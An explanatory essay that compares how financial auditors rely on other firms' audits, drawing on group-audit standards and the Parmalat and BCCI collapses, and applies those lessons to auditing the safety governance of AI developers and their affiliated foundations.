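If another auditor has already examined the foundation, the developer's auditor may be able to use that work. Financial auditors often have to decide whether to rely on another auditor. For example, a manufacturer in Chicago may own a factory in Brazil whose accounts are audited by a Brazilian firm. The manufacturer's auditor has to give one opinion on the group's combined accounts, perhaps without having visited the factory.

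A Chicago auditor can use Brazilian accountants' audit of a client's factory in two established ways. It can treat the accountants as part of its own team, supervise them and take responsibility for all their work. Or it can rely on the Brazilian firm's finished report and tell readers so, which leaves the Brazilian firm responsible for the factory audit. Accountants call the second approach "making reference."

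### Taking full responsibility

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the auditing standards that most countries outside the United States use or adapt. It expects the main auditor to take full responsibility for the group audit. Its *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), which applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2023, lets the main auditor decide what to treat as a component, such as a subsidiary, a branch or a function like payroll. Anyone who does audit work on a component for the group audit is a component auditor and belongs to the main auditor's team, even if they work for a different firm.

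The work runs roughly in this order:

1. Before accepting the job, the main auditor judges whether it can reasonably expect to get enough evidence about the whole group. The group's management must agree to provide the relevant information it knows about and unrestricted access to people within the group.
2. The main auditor chooses the components to examine and asks each component auditor to confirm that they will cooperate and do the work requested.
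3. It checks that the component auditors are competent, have enough time and will comply with the independence rules for the group audit. If inspectors' findings about them are available, it considers those too.
4. It tells them which risks it has identified, how large an error to look for and which smaller errors to report.
5. It supervises them during the work, more closely where the risk is higher. This can mean regular calls, reading their working papers (the notes and documents that record what they tested) or attending their closing meeting with the component's managers.
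6. The component auditors report back on errors, weak controls, breaches of law, suspected fraud and signs of bias among managers, along with their overall findings. The main auditor discusses anything significant with them and decides whether to read more of their papers. If their work is inadequate, it decides what else to test and who should do it.
7. The main auditor signs an opinion that does not mention the component auditors. If a law requires a mention, the report must add that this does not reduce the main auditor's responsibility.

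The standard treats a lack of competence differently from a lack of independence. If the Brazilian firm doesn't know the steel industry well, the Chicago auditor can supervise it more closely or do some of the tests itself. But if the Brazilian firm has broken the independence rules, say by owning shares in the factory, and hasn't corrected this, the Chicago auditor can't use its work. Closer supervision can't fix the problem, because the Chicago auditor would still depend on the judgement of a firm with a reason to overlook problems.

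What an auditor must do when denied access to evidence also depends on the source of the restriction. If the group's own managers block so much evidence that the auditor could give no opinion, the auditor must refuse the job or resign where the law allows. If the restriction is outside the managers' control, the auditor must consider how the missing evidence affects the audit, but need not leave. The IAASB's *Group Audits* project page lists clarifying how to handle such restrictions as one of the revision's aims, and specifically mentions access to the people who govern a component and to its auditors. A refusal by an independent foundation would normally be outside the developer's control, but an auditor might hesitate to accept this at OpenAI, where the two boards overlap heavily.

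Full responsibility would give readers of a safety audit the most assurance, because one firm would have examined both the company and the body overseeing its safety, and would answer for both. It also requires the most cooperation. If the OpenAI Foundation hired a firm to examine the SSC, the Foundation and that firm would both have to agree, preferably before the work started, to let the company's auditor supervise it.

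### Dividing responsibility

US rules also let the main auditor divide responsibility with another auditor. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, sets the conditions in *AS 1206*. CAQ (2024), an alert from the Center for Audit Quality, a US industry body, lists *AS 1206* among the changes for fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2024, when an older standard on other auditors' work also lapsed.

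The main auditor first tells the other auditor in writing that it plans to divide responsibility. The other auditor confirms in writing that it is independent and holds the necessary licence, and it must also state that it did its audit under the PCAOB's standards. The main auditor asks enough questions to satisfy itself that the other auditor knows the relevant accounting and reporting rules. In some cases the other auditor must be registered with the PCAOB, for example if the business it audited is itself a listed company.

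The two auditors also have to make sure that somebody tests how the accounts fit together. Suppose the Brazilian factory sells $40 million of parts to its parent in Chicago. The factory has made a sale, but the group has earned nothing from outsiders, so the combined accounts must leave the $40 million out. Each auditor could audit its own half perfectly and still miss this. In safety governance, the same thing could happen when test results pass from the company to the committee. The company's auditor might confirm that staff sent a briefing on 3 March, and the foundation's auditor might confirm that the committee discussed a briefing on 5 March, without either of them checking that it was the same document.

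Under AS 1206, the main auditor receives the other auditor's finished report but is not required to read its working papers. The main auditor must name the other firm in its own report and disclose how much that firm audited, usually as a percentage of assets or revenue. In the PCAOB's model wording, the main auditor states that its opinion on the subsidiary's figures is "based solely on the report of Firm ABC". If the other firm gave anything other than a clean opinion, the main auditor must generally mention that too.

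If the main auditor doubts the other firm's qualifications or the quality of its audit, it can't divide responsibility by naming that firm and leaving readers to judge its work. It must do the necessary work on that part of the business itself, qualify or withhold its opinion, or withdraw from the audit.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for most other US audits, including those of private companies and charities. Its current standard on group audits, AU-C 600, will be replaced by Statement on Auditing Standards (SAS) 149 for periods ending on or after 15 December 2026, so most audits of accounts for the 2026 calendar year will use the new standard. Journal of Accountancy's *SAS 149 is coming* explains that SAS 149 still lets the main auditor either supervise the other auditor's work or make reference to it, but clears up the term "component auditor",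 which previously could mean either an auditor the main auditor supervised or one whose report it merely cited. SAS 149 calls the cited firm a "referred-to auditor", and that firm is not part of the main auditor's team.

The article advises auditors to decide early whether to make reference to the other auditor's report. This is sensible, because an auditor who finds out in the last month that they can't cite the report can no longer supervise work the other firm has finished. The same would apply to a developer's auditor who was counting on a report about the foundation.

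Under SAS 149, a component can also be a company that the group partly owns and influences but does not control. Getting access to such a company's records can be a problem, since a group with a 30% stake can't order it to share them. The main auditor may be able to use the company's audited accounts as evidence, but must judge whether they are enough and do more work if they are not. So auditors already have experience covering organisations that their client can't command, though not usually ones that oversee the client.

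### A university and its foundation

A public university in the United States often has a legally separate foundation that raises money for it, with its own board and usually its own auditor. Government accounting rules can still require the university to include the foundation in its financial report as a component unit, normally in a separate column. The auditors of many public universities follow Government Auditing Standards, issued by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. For financial audits, these standards incorporate the AICPA's, so the university's auditor has the option to make reference in its report to the other auditor's audit of the foundation.

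The University of Illinois' *Annual Financial Report* for the year to June 2025 is an example. RSM audited the university on behalf of the state's Auditor General. The report also covers eight component units, including the University of Illinois Foundation, an alumni association and a company building a quantum computing park. Together they had a net position (roughly, assets minus liabilities) of about $3.7 billion, compared with $6.7 billion for the university. The university received $291 million in gifts through the foundation that year.

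RSM gave a clean opinion on the university and on the component units' column. It disclosed on the first page of its report that it had not audited seven of the units, including the foundation, which together accounted for 99% of the component units' assets and revenue. Other auditors had examined those seven, and RSM's opinion on the component units, as far as it relates to those amounts, "is based solely on the report of the other auditors".

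The wording is standard. Utah Valley University's auditors used almost the same sentence about its foundation, and the Universities of Wisconsin's auditors used it about a group of campus foundations.

RSM did not name the other firms, although the PCAOB would require it to do so for a listed company. Readers can request the foundation's complete financial statements from a postal address in Champaign, which is given in the university's notes. As a private nonprofit, the foundation follows different accounting rules from the university, which is a public body. The university rearranged the foundation's figures to fit its own format but did not adjust them for the different rules. It disclosed this in the notes, and the separate column for the foundation helps, but anyone who added the two columns together would be combining figures measured differently.

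Even so, this arrangement works reasonably well for its purpose. A bank deciding whether to lend to the university can see which figures RSM tested, which it didn't, and roughly how much money is involved. It would be a good start if an AI developer's audit were as open about what was and wasn't checked at the developer's foundation.

### What reliance on the figures leaves out

Government Auditing Standards require a second report, on the university's internal control over its finances and its compliance with laws and contracts. This is the nearer equivalent of a safety governance audit, because it deals with whether people followed procedures. In the Illinois Auditor General's *Report Required under Government Auditing Standards*, RSM described two problems:

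- The university was slow to cut off departing staff's access to its computer systems. RSM tested 60 departures from the system that holds patients' medical records. In 12 of them the personnel department had told the IT team late, and in eight the person's access ended between 2 and 106 days late. The university had known about this kind of problem since 2022.
- The university had left finished building projects worth $23.6 million in the accounts as unfinished ones, partly because project managers had not entered completion dates.

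RSM found nothing comparable at the foundation because it did not look there. The foundation's auditors had not worked under Government Auditing Standards, so RSM excluded the foundation and the other component units from the second report. If a former employee of the foundation could still open donors' records three months after leaving, the problem would not appear in this report. The foundation's own auditors might have reported such problems separately, but a reader would have to check whether they had.

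Anyone who reads only the financial report could easily miss the exclusion, because the foundation has its own column there and a clean opinion. The two reports also differ on which organisations RSM had not audited. The financial report lists seven, and the second report, dated the same day, adds an eighth, the alumni association. The association accounts for at most about 1% of the component units' money, so the difference barely affects the accounts. But if one firm can describe the limits of its audit differently in two reports, in a field with decades of practice, an auditor of AI safety should expect to need several drafts to describe its own.

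An audit opinion on the foundation's accounts does not cover how its directors made their decisions. For example, the directors approved spending of $168 million from the endowment for the year. Illinois law, as they interpret it, requires them to consider a list of factors where relevant, including the fund's purposes, inflation and the foundation's other resources. An audit of the accounts can establish that the $168 million figure is right, but not whether the directors weighed those factors or simply approved the amount their staff proposed. The foundation's auditor may well have read the minutes, as financial auditors often do when they plan their tests, but its opinion was only on the accounts.

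The OpenAI Foundation's audited accounts could likewise be flawless. They might include the value of its stake in the company and the grants it paid, but they would not show whether the SSC had read a model's test results before the launch. If the company's auditor wrote that it had "relied on the foundation's auditor", that could be true, but readers would learn nothing about safety from it.

The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Relationships between the University of Wisconsin and Certain Affiliated Organizations* (2018) counted 90 organisations with ties to the state's universities. The universities had paid them an estimated $257.9 million over ten years. The university system's governing board had no specific written policy on its main fundraising foundations until December 2017, and it had none on its relationships with the other kinds of organisation. The bureau found this gap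 by examining governance separately. Opinions on the foundations' accounts would not normally reveal it.

### How small risks add up

The overall conclusion of a group audit can be wrong even when every part of the group has been competently audited. An error is material if it is large enough to influence a reasonable reader's decisions. Suppose the main auditor of a group of five subsidiaries sets the threshold for material errors at $10 million. It plans its tests around a lower amount, called performance materiality, of say $7 million, to leave room for undetected errors.

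If the auditors of all five subsidiaries also looked only for errors above $7 million, each might miss an overstatement of $4 million. None would matter much alone, but together they would overstate the group's results by $20 million, twice the material amount. The IAASB uses the term "aggregation risk" for the probability that uncorrected and undetected errors together exceed materiality for the group as a whole.

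To address this, the IAASB requires closer scrutiny of each component: the main auditor must set a performance materiality for each one below the group's own. With a limit of $1.8 million in this example, five errors just under the limit would total less than $9 million. The main auditor uses judgement to set the exact amount. Component auditors must also report errors well below the limit, down to the point where they are clearly trivial for the group, so that the main auditor can add them up.

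A related calculation shows how quickly confidence falls as the number of parts grows. Let *p* be the chance that one part contains a material error that its auditor missed. The chance that this part is sound is then 1 − *p*. If the parts are independent of one another, the chance that all *n* of them are sound is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one contains a missed error is:

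1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With five parts and a 5% chance for each, this is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%. Five audits that are each 95% reliable therefore support only about 77% confidence that all five parts are sound. To get back to 95% overall, each audit would have to be about 99% reliable. (The formula counts only errors that are material by themselves. Small errors that add up would come on top.)

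Independence here means that a missed error in one part makes a missed error in another neither more nor less likely. Missed errors are often not independent, because the subsidiaries may use the same accounting software, answer to the same demanding chief executive or have the same audit firm. The chance of at least one missed error would be 5% if the errors always occurred together and 25% if they never did. The 23% is therefore close to the worst case, and shared causes bring it down.

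But that holds only where the conclusion needs every part to be right. Developers often layer safety checks so that a second check can catch what the first one missed, and shared causes of error do much more harm in that case. Suppose a company's internal safety group and its foundation's committee each miss a dangerous flaw 5% of the time. If they miss flaws independently, both will miss one in 0.25% of cases, or 1 in 400. If the committee sees only the internal group's briefing, it will probably miss whatever the group missed. Both could then miss a flaw in as many as 5% of cases, or 1 in 20, and the committee's check would add almost nothing.

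Nobody has good estimates of these percentages for real safety committees. An auditor can still apply the comparison by first finding out where the committee gets its information. The committee may deserve credit as a separate check if it can question engineers directly or commission its own tests. The auditor should give it much less credit if everything it reads comes from one team at the company, however independent its members are.

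### Applying the conditions to a safety committee

Suppose the OpenAI Foundation hired a firm to examine the SSC, and the company's auditor wanted to use the firm's report. The table shows what five conditions from financial auditing would mean in this case. The last column describes the situation in December 2026, including what the Illinois audit law will require from 2028.

| Condition | In financial auditing | For a safety committee | Is there an AI counterpart? |
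|---|---|---|---|
| Common criteria | Both auditors use the same accounting rules, or one of them audits the conversion | Both judge the committee against the same written requirements | None for an affiliated body; Illinois's criteria apply to the developer |
| Same period | The accounts cover the same year, or the main auditor evaluates the adjustments | Both examine the same model releases | None for an affiliated body; Illinois's yearly audits cover the developer |
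| Competence | Licences, registration in some cases, and the main auditor's own enquiries | The other auditor understands both board procedure and model testing | No licence; a California bill of 2025 proposed registration |
| Independence | Written confirmation; an unresolved breach rules out the work | No financial ties to the developer or the foundation, including grants | Partial; Illinois bars financial interests between auditor and developer |
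| Access to working papers | The main auditor can review a supervised auditor's papers; AS 1206 does not require this for a report it cites | The main auditor can read the interview notes and test records | No general rule; it depends on contracts |

The lack of common criteria is the most serious gap. If the company's auditor required written approval before every release, but cited a report in which another auditor judged the SSC effective because it meets every month, the combined conclusion would have no clear meaning. Financial auditors can adjust figures from one set of accounting rules to another, but there is no way to adjust a finding that the SSC meets every month to show that it approved a particular model before launch.

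Differences in the period covered are also harder to correct. If a subsidiary's financial year ends in September and the group's ends in December, accountants can adjust for large transactions in the three months between. But if the foundation's auditor examined the SSC from January to June and the company launched a model in September, the committee's June meeting would not be evidence about the September launch, and no adjustment could change that. Someone would have to test the launch as well, which might take only a day or two if the foundation's auditor were still available and the foundation agreed.

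Making reference to another auditor's report also depends on trust that AI auditors haven't earned yet. When RSM cites another firm's report on a foundation, readers can assume that the other firm held a licence, followed published standards and used terms with settled meanings. They may lose little if RSM never opened the other firm's files. Readers can assume none of this about a report on a safety committee. From the phrase "based solely on", they would learn who was responsible for the work but not how far to trust it. The main auditor should therefore insist on reading the working papers, even though the PCAOB would not require this in a financial audit. If the foundation refuses, the auditor can still cite the report but should give the company little credit for its findings.

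A main auditor also can't use a percentage of assets or revenue to show how much of a safety committee's work another auditor covered. The PCAOB allows other suitable measures, and the number of decisions examined would be one. The main auditor might write that nine models launched during the year, four needed the committee's approval, and the other auditor examined two of those four approvals. Readers would then know how much of the conclusion came from the other auditor and how much of the committee's work nobody had tested.

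ISA 600 and AS 1206 deal with companies' finances, so they would not directly govern audits of safety governance. The IAASB's general standard for other subjects, ISAE 3000, allows an auditor to use another firm's assurance work if the auditor can be involved enough to accept responsibility for the conclusion. A newer standard, ISSA 5000, covers sustainability reports. Ciferi's *IAASB 2026 updates* lists it among the standards for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Sustainability reports often include emissions from suppliers that the company doesn't control, so their auditors regularly need evidence from organisations that have no obligation to provide it. ISSA 5000 has provisions for using the work of a firm that the auditor can't supervise, which probably makes it the closest existing model for audits that involve an affiliated body.

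Both standards require suitable criteria before an auditor can start, but neither provides any for a committee that can halt an AI release. The developer and the foundation could write their own. To start, they would need only two or three dated requirements that an auditor can check, such as written approval before each launch and a record of the test results the committee received.

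## Where reliance on other auditors has failed

Two corporate collapses show what can go wrong when one auditor depends on another. Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, reported €3.95 billion in a bank account that did not exist. The account supposedly belonged to a subsidiary, and the firm that audited the subsidiary was not the group's main auditor. At the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), two firms each audited part of the bank for more than a decade, and neither had the right to audit all of it.

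Both cases are extreme because they involved large frauds. But people hiding a fraud look for weak points where one auditor relies on another, and honest mistakes can go unnoticed there too.

### Parmalat's missing billions

Grant Thornton's Italian firm audited Parmalat until 1999, when Italian law required it to change auditors. Deloitte's Italian firm then took over the group audit, but Grant Thornton kept one important client, Bonlat, a new Parmalat subsidiary in the Cayman Islands.

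Investors who sued after Parmalat's collapse alleged that the company and Grant Thornton's Italian firm moved the group's fictitious transactions to Bonlat because they feared that new auditors would discover them. The US judge Kaplan (2009), in *In re Parmalat Securities Litigation*, outlined these allegations without ruling on whether they were true. One earlier transaction in the alleged scheme was a sale of 300,000 tons of powdered milk to Cuba for $620 million. The Cuban importer had a real contract with a Parmalat subsidiary in Chile, but at the rate in that contract, 300,000 tons would have lasted about 40 years.

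At the end of 2002, Bonlat supposedly held the €3.95 billion in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York, according to a complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Grant Thornton had a document that appeared to confirm this. The CFO's *Parmalat* recounts that Grant Thornton used the document in its audit of Bonlat, and that Parmalat then included Bonlat's figures in the group accounts. In late 2003, under pressure from Italy's securities regulator, Grant Thornton asked the bank to verify the account. Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole* reported the bank's answer that it had no such relationship with Bonlat and that the document was false. Parmalat announced on 19 December that the account did not exist, and filed for bankruptcy five days later.

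Deloitte was therefore working with figures for Bonlat that another firm had already certified. It could hardly have spotted a forgery in Grant Thornton's files without opening them, but it could have asked Parmalat for permission to write to the bank directly. By autumn 2003 this one account made up about €3.9 billion of the group's €4.2 billion in reported cash. A balance that large justifies writing to the bank even if the main auditor trusts the other firm completely.

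It could also have asked why a company with so much cash kept borrowing. Parmalat told investors it had used spare cash to buy back €2.9 billion of its own debt, but the SEC alleged this was false too. An auditor could have tested that explanation without Grant Thornton's help by checking whether the debt was still outstanding.

Parmalat's auditor, Deloitte, eventually helped expose the fraud. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the collapse began in November 2003, when the auditor questioned a $135 million profit on derivatives. Parmalat had blamed a missed payment to bondholders on a customer, Epicurum. Under pressure from Deloitte, it admitted that Epicurum was its own holding company in the Cayman Islands, according to a case study from the University of Toronto Mississauga.

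An earlier warning came from inside Deloitte in 2002, when its Brazilian firm wanted to add a paragraph to its audit report drawing attention to certain transactions between Parmalat's Brazilian business and related companies. Deloitte's Italian firm disagreed and asked the network's worldwide organisation to settle the matter. The official who took the case decided that saying nothing was unacceptable. A colleague then found that Parmalat's Argentine business had properly disclosed a similar transaction, and concluded that the problem was limited to Brazil. Kaplan found no evidence that the worldwide organisation ever asked the Italian firm whether Parmalat was pressing it to resist disclosure.

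The judge ruled that a jury could find Deloitte's worldwide organisation responsible for its Italian firm, partly because the worldwide organisation had settled this dispute. He did not decide whether Deloitte had taken part in the fraud. Italian authorities indicted the Italian firm along with several Parmalat executives.

Deloitte's Brazilian and Italian firms at least had someone above them both to ask. Deloitte and Grant Thornton did not, and neither would a developer's auditor and a separate firm hired by its foundation. Those two firms' contracts would have to specify in advance how to settle a disagreement about whether a safety committee had approved a model.

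### BCCI's two auditors

BCCI operated mainly through two banks, one registered in Luxembourg, with 47 branches in 13 countries, and the other in the Cayman Islands, with 63 branches in 28 countries. A minister told the UK Parliament that the group's guiding principle was "divide and deceive" (Hansard, 1992).

Ernst & Whinney audited BCCI's holding company and Luxembourg bank, while Price Waterhouse audited the Cayman bank. BCCI's chief financial officer, Masihur Rahman, testified that he had insisted on two of the biggest firms as protection against the group's complicated structure. But because the audit was split, each firm saw only one side of many transactions. If the Luxembourg bank deposited $100 million with the Cayman bank, which then lent it to a borrower who didn't exist, the Luxembourg bank's auditor would see a deposit with a sister bank and a matching confirmation. Only someone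 with access to the Cayman loan files could find out that the money was gone.

In 1985 the Cayman bank's treasury showed a loss of about $500 million, roughly equal to BCCI's capital. BCCI blamed unauthorised trading by a junior officer, and Price Waterhouse accepted this without a full review of the treasury. Ernst & Whinney, which audited the holding company, heard about the problem only in February 1986. That May it told BCCI it would resign unless it could audit the whole group and BCCI improved its management and records. It left after several months of talks, and from 1987 Price Waterhouse was the group's sole auditor.

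The minister told Parliament that the full scale of the fraud at BCCI started to emerge only after Price Waterhouse had taken over the audit worldwide, and even then it took about three years. Price Waterhouse gave clean opinions on the accounts for 1987, 1988 and 1989. A UK disciplinary body later found these opinions inappropriate because they did not properly disclose BCCI's relationship with ICIC, another Cayman group, whose money had helped BCCI to conceal its losses. Accountancy Age's *BCCI* (2006) reports a fine of £150,000 and costs of £825,000. Giving one firm the whole audit made it possible to detect the fraud, but the firm still had to act on what it found.

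Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England in April 1990 that some of BCCI's transactions were "false and deceitful". It signed BCCI's 1989 accounts the same month, after the government of Abu Dhabi promised to support BCCI. The government and related institutions by then held over 77% of BCCI. Regulators closed BCCI in July 1991, after Price Waterhouse reported large-scale fraud.

The official UK inquiry, led by Lord Justice Bingham, examined how regulators had supervised BCCI, so it is not a verdict on the auditors. Bingham doubted that other auditors in the same position would have acted very differently. When Price Waterhouse's successor firm accepted the fine, it quoted this remark and maintained that BCCI had deceived it, according to Accountancy Age's *BCCI*.

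The courts considered the split between the auditors more directly. BCCI's liquidators argued that Ernst & Whinney, as auditor of the holding company, had in effect been supervising Price Waterhouse. The High Court dismissed this part of the claim for lack of relevant facts, but the Court of Appeal reinstated it, according to The Lawyer's *Linklaters goes to Lords over £1.8bn claim against E&Y*. Accountancy Age's *E&Y answers claim* reported that the appeal judges called the barrier between the two banks "a mere shadow" and held that the two sets of auditors had to exchange information constantly. The ruling allowed the claim to go ahead but did not find that Ernst & Whinney had been negligent. The liquidators eventually settled with both firms and Abu Dhabi for $195 million in total, about 2% of the original claim, according to Accountancy Age's *Insolvency*.

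A legal summary of the case, *Bank of Credit and Commerce International (Overseas) Limited (In Liquidation)*, states that an auditor's duty of care could extend to a second bank that had its own auditors. A court would consider, among other things, how far the auditor should have expected the second organisation to rely on its work, and whether the auditor had a chance to disclaim responsibility. The judgment could matter to an AI developer's auditor, at least in England. If a foundation's safety committee regularly reads the company's audit reports, the company's auditor should state in writing whether the committee may rely on them.

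### Does using other auditors usually make audits worse?

Audits of multinational companies commonly involve several firms, as *Coordination and Communication Challenges in Global Audit Groups* (2018) points out, and most of those companies don't collapse. Two famous frauds therefore can't show how often reliance on other auditors fails, so researchers have tried to find out by comparing large numbers of audits.

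*Who Did the Audit?* (Dee, Lulseged and Zhang, 2015) tested whether audit quality suffers when a US-listed company's main auditor leaves part of the work to other firms. It looked at companies whose use of such firms had become public. Share prices fell when investors learned of it, Dee said in *Study calls for audit transparency* (2015). Investors also put a lower value on the profits these companies reported in later quarters, and those profits were of lower quality. But the other firms in the sample were less experienced, according to *Audit Quality and Disclosures of Less-Experienced Participating Audit Firms in PCAOB Filings* (Dee, Zhang and Lulseged, 2020), so the result may be due more to inexperience than to sharing an audit.

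Downey and Bedard (2019), in *Does Information on Audit Participants Explain Audit Quality of U.S. Multinational Corporations?*, used PCAOB data on multinational audits by large international networks. Audits with foreign auditors took more hours but scored lower on several measures of quality. Downey and Bedard infer that a lack of effort was not the cause, which seems right. But the extra hours could mean either that coordinating several firms is hard or that these companies were themselves harder to audit.

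The second possibility is a serious problem for this line of research. *Involvement of Component Auditors in Multinational Group Audits* (Carson, Simnett and colleagues, 2022) used Australian disclosures of the fees groups paid to their main and component auditors, and found that more complex and more international groups were more likely to use component auditors. Those groups would probably have more errors in their accounts whoever audited them.

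An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose 5% of 100 simple groups and 15% of 100 complex groups have a serious error in their accounts. Ten of the simple groups and 80 of the complex ones use other auditors, who make no difference to the error rate. About 14% of the 90 groups that use other auditors would then have a serious error, compared with about 7% of the 110 that don't. A researcher who compared only these figures would conclude that other auditors doubled the error rate. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing groups of similar size and spread, but they can't correct for things they can't measure, such as how chaotic a foreign office is.

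Studies of narrower questions have reported more favorable results for component auditors. *Do Foreign Component Auditors Harm Financial Reporting Quality?* (2021) looked at individual subsidiaries instead of whole groups, and concluded that a component auditor in the subsidiary's own country is probably the best choice for auditing a foreign subsidiary. *Concerted efforts*, a study of multinational groups in China, found that component auditors significantly improved audit quality, and described the US and Australian findings as mixed. A benefit is plausible because a local firm knows the language, the law and which local customs should raise suspicion. The subsidiary study is also closer to the choice a main auditor faces, because a main auditor can't make its client simpler but can choose who audits a foreign subsidiary.

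Investors now have more information for judging these arrangements because rules the PCAOB (2015) adopted require audit firms to disclose the names and locations of other firms that took part in an audit, and how much they did. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) noted that an outside firm may be better than the main auditor, but investors may worry if it works in a country where the PCAOB can't inspect it. Chen and Conaway (2021), in *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?*, found that investors take foreign component auditors into account when valuing US multinationals. In 2022 the PCAOB went beyond disclosure and adopted new rules, including AS 1206, on relying on other firms.

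These comparisons don't show whether a main auditor should supervise another firm or divide responsibility with it. In Australia, for instance, the main auditor is responsible for the whole audit either way. Complexity would again confound a simple comparison of US audits, because auditors are more likely to divide responsibility when they can't easily supervise the other firm.

A safety committee's equivalent of a local auditor might be a firm that has followed the committee for several years and knows which members ask hard questions. The evidence from finance supports checking that firm's experience carefully, but not replacing it with the developer's own auditor just so that only one firm's name is on the report.

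### Five causes of failure

The failures at Parmalat and BCCI had five main causes. All of them could affect an audit of safety governance, though not equally.

Gaps between the auditors' scopes are probably the easiest to prevent. In February 1989, after US prosecutors had charged BCCI with laundering drug money, Price Waterhouse's American firm proposed to review the bank's procedures worldwide. The engagement it signed a month later covered only money laundering, and only at the parts of BCCI involved in the US case. Its programme worked well there, and BCCI's American offices soon handled less money from abroad. But BCCI sent much of that business through other banks instead, and the American firm never learned that BCCI secretly controlled a large US bank, First American.

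At an AI developer, the company's auditor might examine public releases while the foundation's auditor examines the committee's meetings. Both might miss a powerful model that the company uses only internally. The auditors could find this gap by listing every important model and recording who examined the decision to use it. They should also find out who set the boundary between their audits. If a company moves its records of release decisions to the foundation just before a new auditor arrives, that auditor should ask why.

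A weak or dependent auditor is harder to detect from a finished report. BCCI lent money to Price Waterhouse partnerships in Barbados and Panama while they were auditing it. One BCCI official objected that lending to the bank's auditors was improper, but a colleague replied that local law allowed it, and the loan went through. A BCCI affiliate also paid $100,000 to a former partner who had handled the Cayman audits, two years after he left the firm. Price Waterhouse investigated and concluded that the payments were unrelated to the audits.

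Illinois's independence rule does not cover foundation grants to a nonprofit auditor, but these grants carry the same risk in AI. The auditor should disclose payments from every affiliated body, including payments it expects after the audit ends.

Uncritical acceptance did more damage at BCCI than either of these. Rahman testified that he had no access to the underlying loan files and depended on the auditors to check them. The auditors depended on what BCCI's managers told them, and the most senior managers, who knew the truth, were lying. The Independent reported that Bingham judged the Bank of England to have relied too heavily on the auditors.

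In its 1987 audit, Price Waterhouse found that one shipping group owed BCCI $318 million, or 23% of the bank's capital base, and that BCCI probably couldn't enforce its security for the loans. It asked for better records and signed the accounts.

A safety committee could fall into a similar circle without anyone lying. The committee might approve a model because the company's staff had tested it, the company's auditor might accept the approval as evidence of a careful decision, and the committee might then be reassured by the audit. To break the circle, somebody has to look at the original test results. The auditor could pick one claim in the committee's briefing, such as "the model refuses requests for help with biological weapons", and trace it back to the prompts, the answers and the scores.

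Some failures happened because auditors told the wrong people or told them too late. Price Waterhouse's British firm apparently never warned its American affiliate about BCCI's problems. The British firm raised its concerns with the Bank of England between January and April 1990, but according to The Independent, Bingham thought it should have done so more plainly. He recommended that banks' auditors be legally required to report relevant information to the Bank, and the government accepted this.

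A developer's auditor might discover that staff had left a worrying test result out of a briefing to the foundation's committee. Confidentiality terms could prevent the auditor from telling the committee, even if the model's launch was a week away. The auditor should settle what it can disclose before the audit starts, ideally with a clause that lets it contact the committee's chair directly about a serious risk.

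Restricted access is the cause of failure most likely to recur at an affiliated body. At BCCI, Swiss secrecy law kept Price Waterhouse from seeing customers' accounts at one affiliate, and another in Kuwait refused to open its records. The worst obstruction came from BCCI's new controlling shareholders. They had kept its former chief executive, Swaleh Naqvi, as an adviser after he resigned, and BCCI's managers told Price Waterhouse that it could not see the files he was using. Price Waterhouse replied that it could not investigate without them. It then got access and found about 6,000 files, including records of agreements that BCCI had never shown it. By then Naqvi had controlled the files for months and could have altered or destroyed some.

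The threat to stop work succeeded because the shareholders needed the investigation. The same threat might sway the OpenAI Foundation, whose stake could lose value if an audit required by law failed. Anthropic's trustees have no stake to protect, so an auditor would have to appeal to their duties under the trust. In either case, the auditor should ask early for secure copies of important records, because minutes that arrive after eight months of negotiation are weaker evidence.

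### Few decisions, and no bank to write to

Financial auditors have an advantage over safety auditors because accounts have to agree with each other. If one subsidiary records a loan to another, the second should record the same debt. Many figures also involve an outsider who can confirm them. Once Grant Thornton asked Bank of America about the balance, a three-line fax was enough to show that it was false.

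No outsider can confirm that a committee made a sensible decision. An assessor such as METR, which tests AI models, could give the auditor its own copy of a test report, and the auditor could compare it with the copy in the committee's papers. This would show whether the committee saw the real results, but not whether its members were right to approve a model two days after reading about a dangerous capability.

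The number of decisions also matters. Suppose that 5% of a company's 10,000 invoices are wrong. An auditor who tests 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, since the chance that all 60 are correct is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 5%. With little work, the auditor learns something about the other 9,940.

Suppose that a safety committee made 20 release decisions in a year and approved one model that it should have stopped. That is also an error rate of 5%. If the auditor examines five decisions at random, it has a 25% chance of including the bad one. To reach 95%, it would have to examine 19 of the 20, so sampling would save almost no work. The auditor can also infer little from the sample about the other decisions, because each model has different risks and the committee may have been careful with one and careless with the next.

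A false figure in a company's accounts often causes trouble that eventually exposes it. Parmalat's fraud ended soon after the company couldn't pay its bondholders. A bad decision to release an AI model might have no visible effect for years and then contribute to a disaster, so the auditor can't count on a cash shortage or an angry creditor to reveal what it missed.

The auditor should start from the company's own list of models and look for a committee decision on each one that needed one. Examining every decision in the committee's minutes would still miss a model that nobody sent to the committee, which might be the worst failure.

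## Leaving a body out of the audit and saying so

An auditor who can't examine the foundation, and has no other auditor's report on it worth citing, can still examine the developer and state that the audit did not cover the foundation. Accountants do this routinely for companies that rely on another company's computers. A payroll firm may keep all its data at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and the firm's auditor has little chance of inspecting Amazon's data centres. So the auditor tests the payroll firm's own controls and states that it did not test Amazon's.

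Two sets of rules govern these reports. In the United States, the AICPA's SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports cover a company's systems under up to five headings, listed in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The IAASB's counterpart, reprinted in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3402* (2022), is for suppliers whose controls affect their customers' financial reporting. Neither was meant for safety committees, so an auditor of an AI developer would have to work under the more general ISAE 3000 and borrow methods from the other two.

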